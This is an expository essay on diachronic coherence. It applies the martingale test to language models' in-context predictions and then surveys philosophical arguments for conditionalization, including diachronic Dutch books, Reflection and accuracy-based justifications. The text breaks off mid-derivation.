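# Diachronic Coherence and the Martingale Property in Language Models' In-Context Updating

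## Credences, updating and in-context learning

Diachronic coherence is a requirement on how degrees of belief held at different times fit together. For example, a forecaster violates it if she gives rain tomorrow a probability of 30 per cent but is certain that she will raise it to 60 per cent by evening, whatever happens during the day. If she already knows the evidence will lead her to 60 per cent, she should give that probability now. Philosophers and statisticians developed the requirement for people, and researchers have since applied it to large language models, whose predictions change as the text they are given grows. The main tool for this is the martingale test, which compares a model's present prediction with the average of its later ones.

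Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, give an example where the comparison matters. A drug company tests a new headache medicine against ibuprofen in a trial of 100 patients and records whether each is free of symptoms after four hours. Suppose that, halfway through, it gives the first 50 outcomes to a language model and gets a prediction for patient 51. It then has the model make up some further patients, adds them to the data, and gets another prediction for patient 51. It repeats this second step many times, with different made-up patients, and averages the resulting predictions.

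The average prediction after the model invents more patients should match its first prediction, because invented patients provide no new evidence. The model already had all its evidence, the fifty real outcomes and its training, at the start. A made-up run of recoveries may raise one prediction and a run of failures may lower another, but over many repetitions these shifts should balance out. If they don't, the model's own inventions have changed its forecast for a real patient, which Falck and colleagues call an introspective hallucination. That verdict depends on assumptions about what the model's numbers represent and what kind of list it is working from, and both are open to dispute.

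### How a language model produces probabilities

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens (the context), the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into next-token probabilities, which are positive and sum to 1. To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the context, and runs the network again. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, use the question of who directed *Fight Club*: the first draw may yield "David", and the second, with "David" now in the context, "Fincher". The network is deterministic, and the randomness comes from the draws. A continuation generated this way is called a sample path, and the company's made-up patients are an example.

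One-step predictions determine the probability of a whole text, because by the chain rule that probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, points out that a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10^470 possible texts of a hundred tokens, and that the next-token probabilities fix the probability of every one. So a model that can predict patient 51 has also implicitly assigned a probability to every possible list of patients 51 to 100.

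Developers first train such a network on a large body of text, adjusting its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to reduce the log loss, a penalty of minus log p for having given probability p to the token that came next. The penalty is 0.69 for a token that had probability 0.5 and 4.6 for one that had probability 0.01. The average penalty is smallest when the probabilities match the frequencies with which tokens follow such contexts. Developers then train most publicly used models further on instructions and on human ratings of their answers, which moves the probabilities away from those frequencies.

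In-context learning takes place after all this, with the weights fixed. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, illustrate it with a prompt containing a question about which country has Madrid as its capital, the answer "Spain", and then the same question about Paris. The worked example makes "France" a more likely continuation. Fifty patient outcomes in a prompt affect the prediction for the fifty-first in the same way. A fresh prompt starts from the same network, so "learning" here means only that predictions depend on the examples in the context. A model's predictive distribution is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible values of the next observation, given the context so far.

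According to a popular explanation of in-context learning, the model implicitly infers a hidden variable behind the examples and predicts accordingly. This variable, or latent task, might be the rule "name the country" or the true recovery rate of a drug. *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) traces this explanation through several years of work. We need the standard account of how such an inference should go to judge whether a model's predictions behave as the explanation implies.

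### Credence and conditionalization

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, between 0 and 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes two core norms for credences. Probabilism governs credences held at one time: they should obey the laws of probability, so that a credence of 0.7 in rain goes with 0.3 in no rain. Conditionalization governs change. On learning exactly E, the new credence in a hypothesis H should equal the old credence in H given E:

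new P(H) = old P(H | E) = old P(H and E) / old P(E).

To conditionalize on E, an agent first sets the credence of every possibility that E rules out to zero, then multiplies the remaining credences by a common factor so that they sum to 1. The ratio between the credences of any two surviving possibilities stays the same, because E is true in both and so gives no reason to favour either. *Conditionalization*, an entry written for the *Blackwell Companion to Epistemology*, motivates the rule with the idea that if one thought something likely on the supposition that an event happened, one should think it likely on finding out that the event did happen.

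Credences before seeing the evidence are the prior, and credences after seeing it are the posterior. Neither norm much restricts which prior to have. Two people with different priors can see the same fifty patients, conditionalize correctly, and still disagree about the fifty-first.

### A coin of unknown bias

A coin's bias is its long-run proportion of heads. A uniform prior over the bias favours no value from 0 to 1 over another. Under this prior, the probability of heads on the first flip is the average of all the possible biases, 1/2. The middle column below gives the probabilities for two flips, calculated by averaging over the biases. The right-hand column gives the probabilities after conditionalizing on the first flip landing heads.

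| First two flips | Before any flip | After the first lands heads |
|---|---|---|
| heads, heads | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| heads, tails | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| tails, heads | 1/6 | 0 |
| tails, tails | 1/3 | 0 |

The last two rows drop to zero and the first two double. The probability of a second head is therefore 2/3. Had the first flip landed tails, the same procedure would have given 1/3. In general, as Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, set out for their own coin experiment, the probability that the next flip lands heads is

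(1 + heads so far) / (2 + flips so far).

The posterior predictive for a coin is the probability of heads on the next flip, averaged over the coin's possible biases in proportion to their posterior probability. The posterior is a distribution over those biases. After one head it leans towards high values, and after a hundred flips it has narrowed to a peak. The posterior predictive gives only the mean of this distribution, so someone who sees only that a model puts 2/3 on heads cannot tell whether that forecast is based on one flip or a thousand.

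In the table, heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads have the same probability. A sequence is exchangeable when every reordering of it has the same probability, so that only the counts matter. Exchangeability is weaker than independence. The flips here are exchangeable but not independent, because a head is evidence that the coin favors heads and so raises the probability of another head. Patients in a well-run trial are also exchangeable, because the drug's effects don't depend on the order in which patients are listed.

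Before the first flip, the forecaster's probability of heads is 1/2. The flip will change it to either 2/3 or 1/3, each with probability 1/2, so its expected value after the flip is also 1/2. If the first flip is a head, the probability rises to 2/3. A second head would then raise it to 3/4, and a tail would return it to 1/2. The forecaster now considers a head twice as likely as a tail, so the expected value is (2/3 × 3/4) + (1/3 × 1/2) = 2/3, which again equals the current probability. The average has to be weighted by the forecaster's own probabilities, because a plain average of 3/4 and 1/2 would give 5/8.

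A quantity like this, whose expected next value always equals its present value, is called a martingale. Over a hundred flips, the forecast for the coin will usually move some distance from 1/2, but the forecaster cannot predict the direction in advance. *Martingale Score* (2025) applies the same idea to the beliefs that language models state. If their updates are Bayesian, one should not be able to predict from the prior alone whether the next revision will be upward or downward.

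The trial works like the coin. If 30 of the 50 patients recovered and the predictor began with a uniform prior over recovery rates, its probability that patient 51 recovers is 31/52, or about 0.596. If it then invents one patient, that patient recovers with probability 31/52, which raises the prediction for the next patient to 32/53; otherwise the prediction falls to 31/53. The average of these two predictions, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly 31/52. The average remains 31/52 however many patients the predictor invents, provided that it draws each outcome from its current probabilities.

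Coherent updating does not guarantee accurate forecasts. A predictor that starts out convinced that coins nearly always land heads can conditionalize perfectly and still be badly wrong for a long time. Actual models seem to have a similar problem. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) reports that language models often begin with a skewed prior about coins, and that most of their departure from the correct posterior comes from this prior rather than from how they update. A martingale test would not detect the skewed prior, because it measures only how forecasts change.

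### Token probabilities and stated beliefs

The predictor in these examples has credences by stipulation. With a language model, someone has to extract a number and argue that it is a credence. Keeling and Street distinguish three common methods. An experimenter can ask the model how confident it is that Fincher directed *Fight Club* and record the answer, say 75 per cent. The experimenter can also ask who directed the film a hundred times and count how often the model answers "David Fincher", which estimates the probability of that answer by sampling. Or the experimenter can ask whether the claim is true or false and record the token probability of "True". A number that the model reports, or that a judge infers from its text, is a stated belief.

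On its face, a token probability concerns text. Aboulalaâ says that a next-token probability of 0.7 estimates how often that token follows, and is not a degree of belief in a proposition. Wagner and Abend use a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time to show how far a token's probability can differ from an event's. Suppose a model completes a sentence about how the coin landed. If the model continues text as people write it, the probability of "heads" will reflect how often people write "heads", which need not be 60 per cent. If training has shaped the model to give the answer most likely to be right, it should say "heads" every time, and the token's probability should be near 1. The model's output addresses the coin's actual chances only if it states the figure "60 per cent". Wagner and Abend conclude that anyone who wants the probability of an event should have the model state it.

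Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, propose getting something closer to a credence from token probabilities by asking whether a proposition is true, adding up the probability of every way of assenting, and dividing by the total for assent and dissent together. If the ways of saying yes have probability 0.6 and the ways of saying no 0.2, with the rest going to evasions, the credence is 0.75. This attaches the number to a proposition, but the number still depends on the wording of the prompt, and wording can have a large effect. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each model's answer fixed and varied only the text before it. Across five open models and four sets of questions, the average token score of the same answers was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after a prompt that asked for a best guess and a probability.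 Part of the rise is presumably due to format, since a model faced with a bare question may begin with a full sentence instead of the answer itself, but a credence in a fixed proposition should not depend on format.

Stated beliefs also have problems. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) gave five small open models a hard multiple-choice exam, on which they scored between 16 and 29 per cent. The models' stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than the confidence implied by their token probabilities on the same questions. On easier tests, the gap was mostly small and went in either direction. Stated confidence also reflects more than the token probabilities. According to *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), the network's internal activity just after an answer explains a further 38 per cent of the variation in stated confidence,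 after accounting for the answer's token probabilities.

Stronger models give more consistent answers. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked each model about the same case in sixteen different ways, for instance about whether a patient should be tested for kidney disease. Some prompts asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. They inferred a single hidden number per case from some of the responses and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the held-out responses correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, and stated probabilities were a fairly good measure of the hidden number. For weak models, one number explained much less. These results give some reason to take a strong model's stated beliefs seriously, but agreement among answers to one case does not show how those beliefs change when evidence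 arrives. A martingale test on token probabilities and one on stated beliefs measure different things, so a model could pass one and fail the other.

### Three readings of a failed test

Suppose a predictor gives heads a probability of 0.5 on the first flip, then 0.8 on the second if the first lands heads and 0.4 if it lands tails. The average of the two later probabilities is 0.6 rather than 0.5, so the predictor fails the martingale test. We can't tell what went wrong from these three probabilities alone.

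The predictor may have incoherent credences. If, before the first flip, it also gave heads on the second flip a probability of 1/2, then, like the weather forecaster, it held one figure while its own probabilities implied that it would later hold a higher one. The betting argument for conditionalization uses this kind of fault to construct bets that each look fair when offered but together guarantee a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* notes that Bruno de Finetti called degrees of belief "incoherent" if they are open to such a set of bets.

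Alternatively, its credences may be coherent but describe a different kind of sequence. Perhaps it gave the second flip a 0.6 probability of heads from the beginning. Its credences give heads-then-tails a probability of 0.1 and tails-then-heads 0.2, so the order matters and the sequence is not exchangeable. This is an odd way to treat a coin, but many other sequences do depend on order. For example, someone who records each morning whether a patient still has a headache rightly expects later entries to differ from earlier ones. Language models are trained on many kinds of lists, so we can't be sure that a model treats a column of outcomes as the independent trials the experimenter intended. Falck and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be estimating what kind of text it is in, such as a data set or a dialogue, and revising that estimate as it generates.

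Alternatively, the numbers may not be credences at all. Keeling and Street think it plausible that language models have credences, but they find the evidence inconclusive and add that the usual methods might fail to measure credences even if they exist. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish the irrational, which breaks norms that apply to it, from the arational, such as a toaster, to which the norms do not apply. If a model's outputs are arational, a drifting prediction is still a serious engineering defect in a tool for filling in missing patients, but the betting argument has no bearing on it.

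## The betting argument for conditionalization and its limits

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent finds acceptable one by one but that together cost her money whatever happens. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used Dutch books to argue that credences held at one time should obey the laws of probability. In a diachronic Dutch book, the bookie makes some of the bets later, after the agent has learned something. The best-known argument for conditionalization uses a diachronic Dutch book. David Lewis wrote it up as a course handout in 1972. He recalled in *Why conditionalize?* that he thought the argument was well known but had to reconstruct it because he could not find it in print. Paul Teller published it in 1973 with full credit to Lewis, and Lewis's own text appeared in 1999.

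### Four bets

Suppose an agent will learn tomorrow whether E is true. Her credence in E is 0.5 and her credence in H given E is 0.6, so her credence in "E and H" is 0.3. Conditionalization requires her credence in H to be 0.6 if she learns E. She plans to have 0.4 instead, and a bookie knows this.

A bet's fair price is its prize multiplied by the agent's credence that she will win it. Today the bookie sells her three bets at her own fair prices:

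- for 0.30, a bet that pays 1 if E and H are both true;
- for 0.30, a bet that pays 0.60 if E is false;
- for 0.10, a bet that pays 0.20 if E is true.

If E turns out to be true, her credence in H becomes 0.4, and the bookie offers her 0.40 for a bet that pays him 1 if H is true. This price is also fair by her new credence, so she accepts. The table gives her net gain or loss on each bet.

| Bet | E and H | E but not H | not E |
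|---|---|---|---|
| pays 1 if E and H | +0.70 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| pays 0.60 if not E | −0.30 | −0.30 | +0.30 |
| pays 0.20 if E | +0.10 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| sale of a bet on H, if E | −0.60 | +0.40 | no sale |
| Total | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

The first two bets together amount to a conditional bet on H, for which she pays 0.60 and gets her money back if E is false. If E is true, she sells the bet for 0.40, a loss of 0.20. The third bet spreads this loss so that she loses 0.10 whether or not E is true.

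Skyrms (1993), in *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?*, gives the general recipe. Let P(H | E) be the agent's present credence in H given E, and P_E(H) the credence she plans to have in H after learning E. Her guaranteed loss is

[P(H | E) − P_E(H)] × P(E),

which here is 0.2 × 0.5. If the planned credence is too high instead of too low, the bookie takes the other side of every bet.

The argument also needs a converse, since there would be little point in conditionalizing if conditionalizers could also be guaranteed to lose money. Skyrms proved one in 1987. If an agent plans to conditionalize, a bettor can get any payoff by betting with her today alone that he could get by betting with her on both days. As long as her credences today obey the laws of probability, no set of bets made today guarantees her a loss, so no two-day strategy does either.

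The argument should not rest too heavily on the money, because a generous bookie could reverse all four bets and give the same agent a sure gain of 0.10. Lewis located the fault in how she values things, and wrote that such an agent holds "two contradictory opinions about the expected value of the very same transaction". Today she pays 0.60 for a bet on H that is void unless E is true, but she plans to value a bet on H at 0.40 once E has come true, and the two arrangements have the same payoffs in every case. Rescorla, in *A Dutch Book Theorem and Converse Dutch Book Theorem for Kolmogorov Conditionalization*, separates the mathematical theorem from the argument that people build on it. Being open to a sure loss is a practical defect, so the argument needs a step like Lewis's to show that the beliefs behind it are defective as beliefs.

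### Seeing the loss coming

An agent who knows her own plan can work out the table herself. Patrick Maher, developing an idea of Isaac Levi's, objected that she would therefore turn down the first three bets and keep her money.

Skyrms replied that this assumes the bookie leaves when she refuses. If he stays and E comes true, he will offer to buy a bet on H from her for 0.40, and she will accept because that price will then seem fair to her. Today she thinks that such a bet is worth 0.60 if E is true, so she expects to lose 0.20 if the sale takes place. The sale has a probability of 0.5, so refusing today's bets costs her 0.10 on average. Suppose the bookie also pays her a premium of 0.01 on every transaction. She is then certain to lose 0.06 or 0.07 if she accepts everything, but expects to lose 0.095 if she refuses today's bets. She therefore knowingly accepts the sure loss because it is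 smaller.

The bookie's offer is also sincere. If he started with the same credences as the agent and conditionalizes, he will value the bet on H at 0.60 tomorrow and will gladly buy it for 0.40. The agent cannot prevent the trade by deciding today never to bet, because tomorrow she will have different credences and will act on them. If she could choose an updating rule before dealing with such a bettor, conditionalization would be the best choice by her own credences at that time.

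### A plan known in advance

The bookie had to know today which way the agent would deviate tomorrow. Bas van Fraassen pointed out that the bookie has no sure strategy against someone who has made no commitment. If the agent has no plan and will make up her mind after seeing the evidence, the bookie can only sell her the same three bets and hope that she settles on 0.4. If she settles on 0.8 instead, the bet on H now costs him 0.80, and she finishes 0.30 ahead. Had he bet on a rise, he would have lost money in the same way from a fall.

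A Dutch book counts against an agent only if the bookie could have designed it from what she believed and planned when the betting began. With hindsight, one can find bets that would have lost money for anyone who changed her mind. In *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, Mahtani (2015) describes someone who starts the morning with a credence of 1/2 that the cricket will be cancelled and raises it to 3/4 by lunchtime because of dark clouds. A bookie who foresaw the change could have bought a bet on cancellation from her for 0.50 and sold it back for 0.75, but nobody would call her incoherent.

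Skyrms says that Lewis's proof does not show that one must have an updating rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly concludes that the argument rules out, at most, planning to depart from conditionalization with some definite probability of following through. (If the agent may not follow through, the bookie can sometimes protect himself with a side bet on whether she will.) Someone who had no plan and happens to arrive at 0.4 has broken the rule as textbooks state it, but no bookie could have been certain of a profit.

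### Evidence that forms a partition

The possible pieces of evidence must also form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them is true. In the example they are E and not-E, and the agent is sure to learn which is true. If E could be true without anyone finding out in time, the bookie might never make his purchase, and the agent would then be 0.50 ahead if H were true.

Gallow shows in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import* that even conditionalizers are vulnerable when the possible pieces of evidence overlap. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be in any of three boxes. Tomorrow an assistant who knows where it is will truthfully tell the agent either that it is not in box 1 or that it is not in box 3. Conditionalizing on either statement raises her credence in box 2 from 1/3 to 1/2, and she can foresee this today. A bookie can buy a bet on box 2 from her today for 1/3 and sell it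 back tomorrow for 1/2, making 1/6 whatever the assistant says.

The remedy in this case is familiar from the Monty Hall puzzle. The agent has learned that box 1 is empty and also that the assistant chose to say so. His two possible remarks exclude each other, so they do form a partition. If he chooses at random when both boxes are empty, conditionalizing on his remark leaves her probability for box 2 at 1/3, and the bookie has nothing to exploit. Gallow suggests, however, that not every learning situation contains such a partition. A defender of the argument can insist that ideally rational agents always learn from a partition, which Gallow thinks was Lewis's own view, or can limit the rule to situations where one exists.

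Nilanjan Das connects this difficulty with evidence externalism, the view that a person's evidence can include facts about the world outside her. Suppose a wall is certain to look red to our agent tomorrow, and she gives credence 0.5 each to its being red and its being white under red light. On an externalist view, if the wall is red, she may see that it is, and her credence in red goes to 1. If it is white, she learns only that it looks red, which she expected, and her credence in red stays at 0.5. The first body of evidence rules out white and the second rules out nothing, so they overlap. Today the bookie sells her, for 0.25, a bet that pays 0.50 if the wall is white. Tomorrow, if her credence in red is still 0.5, he sells her, for 0.50, a bet that pays 1 if it is red. She loses 0.25 whether the wall is red or white, even though she conditionalized on her evidence.

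Externalists deny that people can always tell what evidence they have, so they will not accept the reply that she should notice that her credence has not risen and conclude that the wall is white. Someone who rejects externalism could say that her evidence is the same in both cases, but then the betting argument depends on a disputed theory of what evidence is, which is Das's complaint.

Lewis also assumed that whatever the agent becomes certain of is true. Rescorla, in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, drops this assumption, since people misread instruments and believe false reports. Suppose the agent and the bookie both become certain of E, but E and H are both false. The bet against E pays her 0.60, she keeps the 0.40 from the sale, and she ends up 0.30 ahead. Rescorla's repair is to make tomorrow's bet conditional on E too, so that it is void if E is false. She has then bought a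 conditional bet for 0.60 and sold the same bet for 0.40. If E is true, she loses 0.20 on the pair and gains 0.10 on the side bet. If E is false, the pair is void and she loses the side bet's price of 0.10. She therefore loses 0.10 overall whether or not E is true. The converse result also carries over, so no such book exists against a conditionalizer whose credences obey the probability laws.

Other restrictions are less serious. The formula for conditional credence divides by P(E), so it is undefined for evidence that had probability zero, such as the exact value of a continuous quantity. Rescorla has proved a Dutch book theorem and its converse for a more general rule that covers many such cases. Sometimes experience makes no proposition certain, as when a glimpse in bad light only raises one's credence that a cloth is green. For these cases, Richard Jeffrey's rule keeps the old credences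 conditional on each possibility and averages them, weighted by the new credences in those possibilities. Brad Armendt constructed a Dutch book against people who plan to violate this rule.

### Bets at fair prices

People don't accept every bet at the price their credences imply. They may dislike gambling, or value a second hundred pounds less than the first. Buying a bet can also affect whether its proposition is true. A blog post, *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument*, gives the example of a bet that one will buy no bets today. However likely that is, one should not pay much for the bet, because buying it makes the proposition false.

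The post proposes a repair that compares any agent with faulty credences to a second agent who has the same credences but cares only about the expected profit on whatever bet is in front of her. The second agent accepts the bets in the Dutch book, and the argument takes her choices to be irrational. Her desires are odd but not irrational, and she reasons correctly from her beliefs and desires to her choices, so the fault must lie in her credences. Since whether beliefs are rational does not depend on what the believer wants, the first agent's credences are at fault too. The weakest step is the claim that the second agent's choices are irrational, given that she cares about each bet separately and never about the total. The author admits to being uneasy about this step, but notes that Skyrms's analysis helps by explaining why an agent who does care about the total would still accept the bets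 against a deviant updating plan. No parallel explanation is available for the Dutch book argument that credences should add up properly at a single time.

### Two people, one bookie

In 1991, David Christensen granted all the assumptions but asked why a sure loss spread over two times should matter. In his example, his credence in rain is 25 per cent and his wife's is 50. A bookie bets 1 dollar against his 3 that it will rain, and 2 dollars against her 2 that it won't. Each bet is fair by the credence of the person who takes it. If it rains, the husband loses 3 dollars and the wife wins 2; if it stays dry, he wins 1 and she loses 2. The couple lose a dollar in either case, but neither of them is irrational, because two people may reasonably disagree about the weather. Christensen asks why, then, a person's beliefs on Monday should have to fit with her beliefs on Tuesday.

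Darrell Rowbottom answered that a couple with a joint account would be foolish to keep losing money in this way when they could simply talk to each other. In *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, Easwaran and Stern generalize this reply. They argue that credences held by different people, or by one person at different times, ought to cohere whenever the holders share a goal and can coordinate to pursue it. Nothing important depends on whether the couple agree about rain while they are in the car park, but if she then goes into the shop and buys strawberries and cheese for a picnic while he buys a roast to eat by the fire, they have wasted money and spoiled dinner. Easwaran and Stern also imagine two mathematicians in 1965, one in Berkeley and the other in Leningrad, who each have half of the solution to a famous problem but can't write to each other. They consider this a tragedy, but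 not a case of irrationality.

On this view, memory and intention connect a person's successive selves, so they usually meet both conditions, but not always. Saul on the road to Damascus acquires new aims and may regard his earlier self as an opponent. Someone who has drunk too much cannot pass on what she knew last night. Easwaran and Stern accept that conditionalization is therefore not a universal requirement of rationality.

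Skyrms's way of setting up the theorem suggests a different answer. He applies the terms "coherent" and "incoherent" to a strategy, which is today's prices together with today's rule for revising them, and he says that scepticism like Christensen's comes from looking at pairs of credences instead. The agent in the first example has a conflict at a single time, between her credence of 0.6 in H given E and her plan to move to 0.4, whereas the husband has no plan to adopt his wife's opinion. I think this is the better reply for the argument about plans, but it means the argument doesn't apply to an agent who has no plan, whose Monday and Tuesday credences may be no more closely related than the couple's.

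 This reading also explains why an argument about bets can say so much about intentions and so little about what anyone ends up believing.

### Reflection, and the worry that the argument proves too much

In 1984 van Fraassen used the same construction to defend a principle he called Reflection, under which one's credence in H, conditional on one's later credence in H being r, should be r. An agent who satisfies it treats her future self as an expert, and her present credence in H equals the average of the credences she might come to have, weighted by their probabilities.

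Mahtani's example is Delia, who at the start of an evening has a credence of 0.7 that kebabs are healthy. She thinks there is a probability of 0.2 that by ten o'clock she will be drunk and have a credence of 0.9. Even supposing that this happens, she gives their healthiness only 0.7, because drink is no evidence about kebabs. She therefore violates Reflection, and a bookie can exploit it:

- Early in the evening she pays 0.04 for a bet that returns 0.20 if her credence at ten is 0.9.
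- At the same time she receives 0.70 for a bet on which she must pay 1 if kebabs are healthy, and which is void unless her credence at ten is 0.9.
- At ten, if her credence is 0.9, she pays 0.90 for a bet that returns 1 if kebabs are healthy.

If she gets drunk and changes her mind, she gains 0.16 on the first bet and loses 0.20 on the other two, for a net loss of 0.04. If she doesn't, she also loses 0.04, the amount she paid at the start.

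Most philosophers think Delia is being sensible. William Talbott described a person who is nearly certain that she had spaghetti last night, but knows that in a year she will have forgotten and will put the probability at 0.1, the share of evenings on which she eats it. She should not lower her credence now. Christensen's example is a drug that will convince its user that he can fly. If the betting argument implies that these people are irrational, perhaps it also fails to justify conditionalization.

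Briggs tried to separate the two arguments by asking whether the bets an agent actually accepts would lose money in every possible world, including worlds where her beliefs are different. Suppose Delia stays sober, so only the first two bets take place. In a world where her credence at ten was 0.9 and kebabs are unhealthy, those two bets would have earned her 0.16 and 0.70, a gain of 0.86. Her actual bets are therefore not bound to lose, and Briggs diagnoses self-doubt instead of incoherence. For the agent who plans not to conditionalize, Briggs follows Lewis in assuming that she cannot be mistaken about her evidence. Once she learns that E is false, worlds where E is true no longer count, and her bets lose in all the remaining worlds.

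Mahtani (2012), in *Diachronic Dutch Books*, objected that this test gives the wrong result if Delia will know at ten what her credence is. Her evidence will then rule out the worlds where her credence is different, so she counts as incoherent under the test. But knowing one's own mind better can hardly turn self-doubt into incoherence. Briggs was willing to accept the result, arguing that a coherent agent is certain that she will conditionalize. Mahtani thought this too strict, because someone who works quickly through a chess position and reaches the right answer may be unsure that she reasoned correctly without being incoherent.

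In her 2015 paper, Mahtani proposed a different test, modelled on logical consistency. A set of sentences is logically inconsistent if no interpretation of its non-logical words makes all of them true. Likewise, she suggests, bets reveal incoherence only if they lose money under every interpretation of the claims they are about. The book against Delia fails this test because some of its bets concern her own credences. If "credence" meant half of a person's actual credence, "her credence at ten is 0.9" could be false while her actual credence was 0.9. The first bet would then cost her 0.04, the second would be void, and the third could earn her 0.10. The book against a planned departure from conditionalization passes because it guarantees a loss whatever E and H mean. Mahtani still leaves the status of conditionalization open, partly because the rule seems to forbid forgetting. Rescorla objects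 that people bet on propositions, whose meaning is fixed, not on strings of words. Joel Pust argues that a better account of logical form would reinstate the book against Delia.

Rescorla's own solution is to point out that the bookie must know Delia's exact credence at ten to offer her the third bet at the right moment, and he could be wrong about it. If he wrongly thinks she is sober, he will not make the offer, and she will finish 0.86 ahead if kebabs are unhealthy. He cannot rely on asking her, because she might misjudge her credence too. The Dutch book against non-conditionalizers still works when the bookie can be mistaken about E, because tomorrow's bet is conditional on E. Rescorla also proves that no similar repair can save the Dutch book argument for Reflection. If evidence about credences can be false, an agent who conditionalizes and obeys the probability laws is safe from a sure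 loss, whether or not she satisfies Reflection.

Of these proposals, Rescorla's gives the cleanest separation, but it requires taking seriously possibilities that idealized models usually exclude. Richard Pettigrew attributes Delia's loss to a more familiar fault, her departure from conditionalization at ten, when drink rather than evidence would change her mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, this may not settle the matter, because someone who violates Reflection is vulnerable to the Dutch book whether or not she has adopted an updating rule. Briggs showed that, under some idealizing assumptions, anyone who is certain that she will conditionalize on true evidence must satisfy Reflection. An agent who violates Reflection may therefore have inconsistent attitudes, or she may have consistent attitudes but distrust her future self.

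The theorem does not imply that an agent should make her beliefs coherent whatever the consequences. In Skyrms's example, Ulysses expects the Sirens' song to convince him that it is safe to sail closer. He could make that change agree with conditionalization by deciding now that sailing closer would be safe if he heard the song. Skyrms says that the theorem gives Ulysses no reason to do this, and that the disadvantages of coherence have to be weighed like any others.

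### Propositions that contain "if"

*Dutch Books, Indicative Conditionals, and Rational Updating* (McNamara and Zhang, 2024) identifies an assumption in Lewis's argument that earlier critics had missed. Someone has rolled a fair die, and you consider the conditional that if it landed on a low number (1, 2 or 3), it landed on 2. The natural credence to give this conditional is 1/3. If you then learn that the number is even, you become certain of the conditional, because 2 is the only low even number. Conditionalization does not allow this. Your earlier credence that the number was even and the conditional true was at most 1/3, and dividing that by your credence of 1/2 in "even" gives at most 2/3.

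A bookie seems able to profit from these natural answers. He sells you a bet for $11 that pays $25 if the number is even, and buys a bet from you for $10 that pays $30 if the number is even and the conditional is true. If the number is even, he then sells you a bet for $25 that pays $30 if the conditional is true. You lose $1 in every case.

Before the roll was revealed, you were already certain that if the number is even, then if it is low it is 2. Given that certainty, you cannot lose the last bet if the bookie offers it, but the calculation treats losing it as possible. Once that possibility is removed, you come out 29 dollars ahead in one case, so an overall loss is no longer certain. Lewis had assumed that a plan to bet on a proposition after learning E always has the same payoffs as a particular pair of bets made today. McNamara and Zhang reject this for propositions that contain conditionals.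 They prove that if you value such plans in the way they suggest, the safe rule is instead that, after learning A, your credence in B should equal your earlier credence, given A, in "if A then B".

On most theories of conditionals, the new rule agrees with ordinary conditionalization when neither A nor B contains an "if". Lewis's result therefore still holds for plain factual propositions, such as that a coin lands heads or that a patient recovers.

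### Accuracy in place of money

Other arguments judge credences by their distance from the truth rather than by betting losses. A common measure is the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared differences between each credence and the truth, counting truth as 1 and falsehood as 0, so lower scores are better.

Hilary Greaves and David Wallace argued in 2006 that, judged by her present credences, an agent expects to be most accurate if she plans to conditionalize. In the example from the beginning, she gives H a credence of 0.6 if E is true. If she then holds 0.4, her expected penalty for H is

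0.6 × (1 − 0.4)² + 0.4 × (0.4)² = 0.28,

whereas holding 0.6 would give 0.24. In general, holding x when one's conditional credence is p adds (x − p)² to the expected penalty, so the best plan is always x = p. No money changes hands, and nobody need be willing to bet. The agent fails by a standard that belongs to belief itself, which answers the complaint that Dutch books reveal only a practical defect. But as Easwaran and Stern point out, this argument, too, supports only planning to conditionalize. It evaluates tomorrow's credences from today's point of view, and an agent whose point of view has changed by tomorrow may see things differently.

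Briggs and Pettigrew (2020) aimed to justify a requirement on the earlier and later credences together. They add up the inaccuracy of both and show that, if the later credences do not come from the earlier ones by conditionalization, some other combination of initial credences and updating plan has a lower total whatever the truth turns out to be. In our example, the agent's credences today are 0.3 in "E and H", 0.2 in "E but not H" and 0.5 in "not E". An alternative agent has credences of 0.235, 0.265 and 0.5, and plans to conditionalize, which would give H a credence of 0.47 after E. For each of the three possibilities, the table gives the sum of today's and tomorrow's Brier scores.

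| What is true | Plan to hold 0.4 | Conditionalizing alternative |
|---|---|---|
| E and H | 1.500 | 1.467 |
| E but not H | 1.300 | 1.287 |
| not E | 0.380 | 0.375 |

The alternative has greater total accuracy in every case, so the argument holds whatever the agent thinks is likely, but it assumes that she cares about the total. To get this improvement, she would have to change both today's credences and tomorrow's plan, and in some cases a gain in accuracy at one time makes up for a loss at the other.

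Christensen's couple, with credences of 0.25 and 0.5 in rain, have a combined Brier score of 0.813 if it rains and 0.313 if it doesn't. If both moved to 0.375, the scores would fall to 0.781 and 0.281, an improvement in either case. But this gives neither of them a reason to move unless they have some reason to care about their joint accuracy. Easwaran and Stern conclude that anyone who thinks a person's successive selves must pursue total accuracy, while separate people need not, has to explain the difference.

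## What the martingale condition requires of a sequence of predictions

An agent who plans to conditionalize cannot expect her credence in a proposition to rise, or to fall. Suppose she will learn exactly one of E1, ..., Ek, which form a partition of the kind the betting argument needs. H can be true together with E1, or with E2, and so on, so her credences today satisfy

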